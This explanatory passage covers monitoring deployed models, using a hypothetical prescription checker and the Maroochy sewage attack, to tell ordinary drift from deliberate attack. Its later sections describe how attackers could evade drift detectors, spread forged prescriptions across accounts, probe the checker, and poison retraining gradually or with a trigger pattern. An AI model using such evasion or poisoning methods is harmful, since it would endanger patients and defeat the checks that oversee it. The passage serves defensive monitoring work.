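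Their method calculates an upper bound U on the error rate before release and a lower bound L on the average error rate since release. It raises an alarm when:

L > U + ε

Here ε is the rise staff will tolerate. The method calculates L so that it is likely to hold on every day at once, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a limit staff choose. The method needs a label for every case it counts, and the labelled cases have to be a fair sample.

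A monitor that averages errors since release reacts slowly after a long good record. If the prescription checker has an error rate of 1.0% for 100 days and then 1.5%, the average takes another 100 days to reach 1.25%. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) presents an alternative based on betting. A statistician starts with £1 and bets on each labelled case that the error rate is above its limit. If the rate is within the limit, the odds don't favour the statistician, and the chance of ever turning £1 into £20 is at most one in 20. Reaching £20 is therefore good evidence that the rate is too high. The paper also gives bounds on how long detection takes, under some conditions. For a related method, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay is shorter when the shift does more harm.

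Labels are usually the expensive part of monitoring. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs fewer of them, because a second model guesses the missing labels and the method then corrects for its mistakes. Suppose the second model's guesses imply that the prescription checker is wrong on 1.8% of unlabelled prescriptions. On the labelled ones, its guesses imply an error rate of 1.7%, but pharmacists find only 1.2%. The guesses are 0.5 percentage points too high there, so subtracting 0.5 points from 1.8% gives an estimated error rate of 1.3% for the checker.

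In one experiment, the monitor received one labelled and 15 unlabelled pictures at each step while the researchers gradually added noise. The classifier's error rate passed its limit at step 600. The combined monitor, which used both kinds of picture, raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the labels did so at about step 800. A third monitor, which used no labels, raised no alarm. Raising the alarm 40 steps earlier is a useful but modest gain, and the settings allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, which a hospital might find too high.

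| Monitor | Labels needed | Common reason for a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor self-check | None | A limit that is too strict |
| Two-sample test | None to detect a shift, some to judge its harm | A real but harmless change |
| Error tracking with labels | One for every case counted | Chance, up to the chosen limit, or an unrepresentative sample |
| Error tracking with some guessed labels | A few at each step | The same |
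| Error tracking without labels | None | Wrong assumptions about how reliable the model's confidence is |

### Twenty forged prescriptions in a million

Suppose the national checker normally gives the wrong answer on 1.0% of prescriptions, and a change in prescribing raises this to 1.5%. That is 5,000 more errors a day. To detect the rise, pharmacists label a random sample of prescriptions. If they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm in a one-sided test and want an 80% chance of detecting the rise, they need:

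n = ((1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842 × √(0.015 × 0.985)) / 0.005)² ≈ 2,800

The values 1.645 and 0.842 are the numbers of standard deviations that correspond to 5% and 80%. The sample would contain about 28 errors at the old rate and 42 at the new one. Labelling the sample would be practical because it is less than 0.3% of one day's prescriptions.

Now suppose the checker's error rate is still 1.0%, but thieves get 20 forged opioid prescriptions past it in a day. The average error rate rises by 0.002 percentage points. The chance that the sample contains even one of the forgeries is 1 − (1 − 0.0028)^20, or about 5%. If it did contain one, the pharmacists would find one more error than usual, but their total would still look normal. To detect such a small rise from the average alone, they would have to label about 150 million prescriptions, or every prescription for five months.

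### Looking for an attacker

A security team would be more likely to find the forgeries if it ignored the average and looked for rare events. If only one prescription a day is normally for a certain dose, 20 in a day would stand out. Rabanser and colleagues similarly suggest that outlier detection may work better when a change affects only a small share of inputs.

The thieves could spread the forgeries across five doctors' accounts, so that each account sent only four. The team would then need to find what linked the accounts, such as logins from the same computer. It could also look for probing, such as the same prescription submitted 200 times with small changes until the checker accepted it. A thief with a private copy of the checker could run these trials without the team seeing them.

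Outsiders can report problems before any attack. A researcher may disclose a weakness, or a pharmacist may phone about an odd prescription, but these reports help only if somebody attends to them, as Cline's unanswered security inbox showed.

This kind of monitoring depends more on records of who did what and when than on labels. The FDA recommends event detection and logging as one category of security controls for medical devices.

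False alarms are a serious problem here too. Suppose 100,000 doctors use the checker and a rule wrongly flags one in 1,000 of them each day. The security team would get 100 false alarms a day. If there were one real attack a month, that would be about 3,000 false alarms for each attack. Ordinary change would cause some of them. For example, a new pain clinic would bring a cluster of new accounts at one address, all prescribing opioids.

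Adaptive attackers can often avoid detectors. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) showed that commonly used drift detectors miss changes that follow certain patterns.

### Looking for intent in the data

According to *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018), drift caused by an attacker differs from other drift in that only the malicious inputs change, the change depends on the model in use, and the purpose is always to make that model fail.

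To help tell wear from attack, the hospital could run a backup model that no outsider has had access to. A worn X-ray detector would probably make both models less accurate, while an attack designed for the main model might not affect the backup. But attacks often work on models they weren't designed for. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) simulated attackers who knew a tenth of the victim's original training data and practised on their own models. The malware these attackers disguised usually fooled the victim's classifier too. So if both of the hospital's models become less accurate, it still can't rule out an attack.

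Drift alarms are little help in telling whether a change was deliberate. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, poisoned the training data of five classifiers that learn continuously from the network traffic of internet-connected devices, and checked whether drift alarms coincided with poisoned samples. In one set-up, one of 24 alarms coincided with a poisoned sample. When the poisoning consisted of wrong labels, none did. One classifier set off 13 alarms with no poisoning and 10 when every label was wrong.

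One match in 24 alarms is oddly low. The researchers had poisoned two in five samples, so alarms at random moments should have matched about ten. A drift detector reacts to a run of errors, so the sample that sets it off may not be one that caused the errors. The way the researchers matched alarms to samples may also have lowered the count. Still, Nwokoye and colleagues are right to warn against treating a drift alarm as proof of poisoning.

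Language models could help staff work out causes from logs. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) had a model explain why robots had failed at kitchen tasks. Another language model judged that these explanations matched the experts' in 76% of simulated failures and 57% of real ones. Newer models would probably do better, but nobody was trying to disguise the causes of these failures.

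### The Maroochy sewage attack

In early 2000 a newly installed control system for the sewers of Maroochy Shire, in Queensland, Australia, began to malfunction. Pumps stopped when they should have been running, alarms didn't reach the central computer, and pumping stations lost contact with it. The system had no AI, but the engineers faced the same problem of diagnosis. Before late January it had never recorded more than three or four faults a day, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022).

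The council suspected equipment trouble, which was a reasonable guess for a new system. It called back the contractor, Hunter Watertech, which reinstalled and checked the system. Abrams and Weiss report in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* that the engineer in charge of the sewers later thought it had been easier at first to blame installation errors. But after the reinstallation, the pumping stations' settings kept changing in ways the system couldn't have produced by itself.

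The system had kept no logs, so the contractor installed a program to record all the radio traffic. An employee, Mr Yager, traced the disruptive messages to pumping station 14. He went there and found the station working properly, with no sign of tampering. He changed its number to 3, so that any further message from "station 14" had to be false.

On 16 March, Yager briefly blocked false messages from station 14, and the intruder then began using station number 1. This was much better evidence of an attack than the faults were, because a broken pump doesn't change its identity when blocked. An AI developer could likewise change something that only an attacker would respond to, such as a limit on submissions from each account.

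The attack continued after the correct diagnosis. Ten days later, about 800,000 litres of raw sewage escaped because crews working the pumps by hand couldn't make up for the loss of central control. On 23 April police stopped Vitek Boden, Hunter Watertech's former site supervisor, whom the council had refused a job. They found a laptop, a radio and one of the contractor's control devices in his car. A court sentenced him to two years in prison.

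Even then, the causes were hard to separate. At the trial, Boden argued that malfunctions or staff errors could have produced some of the messages, and noted that identical messages had come from other addresses. The experts replied that maintenance staff had sent those while trying to repair the damage. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the last intrusion was in April, but faults didn't return to their normal level until October.

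Mistaking an ordinary fault for an attack sends people looking for an opponent while the fault continues, as happened when Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack during their outage. Mistaking an attack for ordinary change also wastes time, and it can help the attacker if the model learns from new data.

### Poisoning disguised as drift

The usual remedy for drift is to retrain the model on recent data. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, describe how an attacker could exploit this. False data injected while the real data is stable can make the system adapt to a change that never happened. During a real change, it can slow or reverse the adaptation. It can also waste the time of experts who label the data, because the false cases look new and therefore worth labelling.

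Korycki and Krawczyk tested five existing drift detectors on 12 streams of data. In one kind of attack, they gave wrong labels to between 5% and 25% of the cases. In another, they inserted up to 100 groups of 250 artificial cases, each group consistent enough to look like a real new pattern. The artificial groups did more damage than the wrong labels, and under the heaviest attack the classifiers relying on these detectors did worse than random guessing. In a stream of a million cases, 100 such groups would make up only 2.5% of the data.

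Their own detector, a small neural network that gives less weight to cases that look corrupted, performed much better. But the simulated attacker didn't study that detector and adapt its method in response, so the result is weak evidence that the detector would work against an attacker who did.

Correct labels don't prevent this kind of attack. Suppose thieves send the prescription checker many harmless prescriptions that all include the same rare vitamin. The drift monitor flags them as unusual, pharmacists correctly mark them as safe, and the manufacturer adds them to the training data. The checker may learn to treat the vitamin as a sign of safety, and may then approve a forged opioid prescription that includes it.

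Yang and colleagues studied an attack like this on malware detection. The attacker added a hidden pattern to harmless files, and the defender retrained on the files that its drift detector considered most unusual. This could let the poisoned files into the training data. With some detectors, however, more poisoned files made the attack less successful, because the retrained detector began to treat the pattern as unusual. The experiment assumed that every file added in retraining came from the attacker, which probably exaggerates the danger.

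An attacker could also spread the poisoned data over many updates. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) lists this as a question for future research. Suppose the manufacturer retrains the checker every month and accepts a new version if its approval rate for opioids is within one percentage point of the last version's. An attacker could raise the rate by 12 points in a year without any version being rejected. Comparing each version with the original on a fixed set of prescriptions would reveal the change much sooner, though the manufacturer would have to allow for real changes in medical practice.

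A security case should state its assumption about how often an attacker can poison an update. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) distinguishes attackers who poison only a fixed number of updates, however long the system runs, from those who poison a steady share of them. Someone who broke in once would be in the first group, and a dishonest data supplier in the second.

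Defending against data poisoning can also do harm when there is no attack. Nwokoye and colleagues tested a defence that adds deliberately corrupted samples to the training data. One defended classifier reached 91% accuracy when every original label was wrong, but with no attack the same defence cut its accuracy from 94% to 11%.

### Responding before anyone knows the cause

Staff can stop a system or switch to a fallback before they know what is wrong. Suppose 3% of the national checker's prescriptions are for opioids, and the country has 10,000 pharmacies. Pharmacists could check all the opioid prescriptions by hand, which would give each pharmacy about three a day. These checks would help whether thieves were forging prescriptions or the checker had misunderstood a new drug. The operator would have to try the fallback at full scale beforehand. Maroochy's crews could work pumps by hand,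 but not well enough to prevent a spill.

Staff should also save the logs, the recent inputs and the exact version of the model before they reinstall anything. An alarm may trigger a review that reopens the safety case or the security case, but staff can't wait for that review before taking these steps.

Other responses depend on the diagnosis.

| Response | If the cause is ordinary change | If the cause is an attack |
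|---|---|---|
| Retrain on recent data | Often the right repair | May teach the model what the attacker wants |
| Block accounts | Stops innocent doctors from prescribing | Stops the attacker, at least until they get new accounts |
| Patch a weakness | Leaves the drift in place | Closes the way in |
| Report the problem | Tell the manufacturer and other users what has changed | Warn them about the weakness, and tell the police |

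Retraining is the hardest to postpone. If the error rate has risen from 1.0% to 1.5% through ordinary change, each day of waiting adds 5,000 errors. Going back to last month's version wouldn't help, because the prescriptions have changed and the old version would get them wrong too.

One compromise is to retrain only on the random samples that pharmacists have already labelled, and leave out the cases that the drift monitor flagged. At 2,800 a day, the manufacturer would have 84,000 labelled prescriptions after 30 days. If thieves sent 20 forgeries a day, the random samples would contain fewer than two of the 600 forgeries on average, while a set chosen for being unusual might contain most of them. This works only while the attacker supplies a tiny share of the inputs, because someone who could supply 5% of all prescriptions would also supply about 5% of the random sample.
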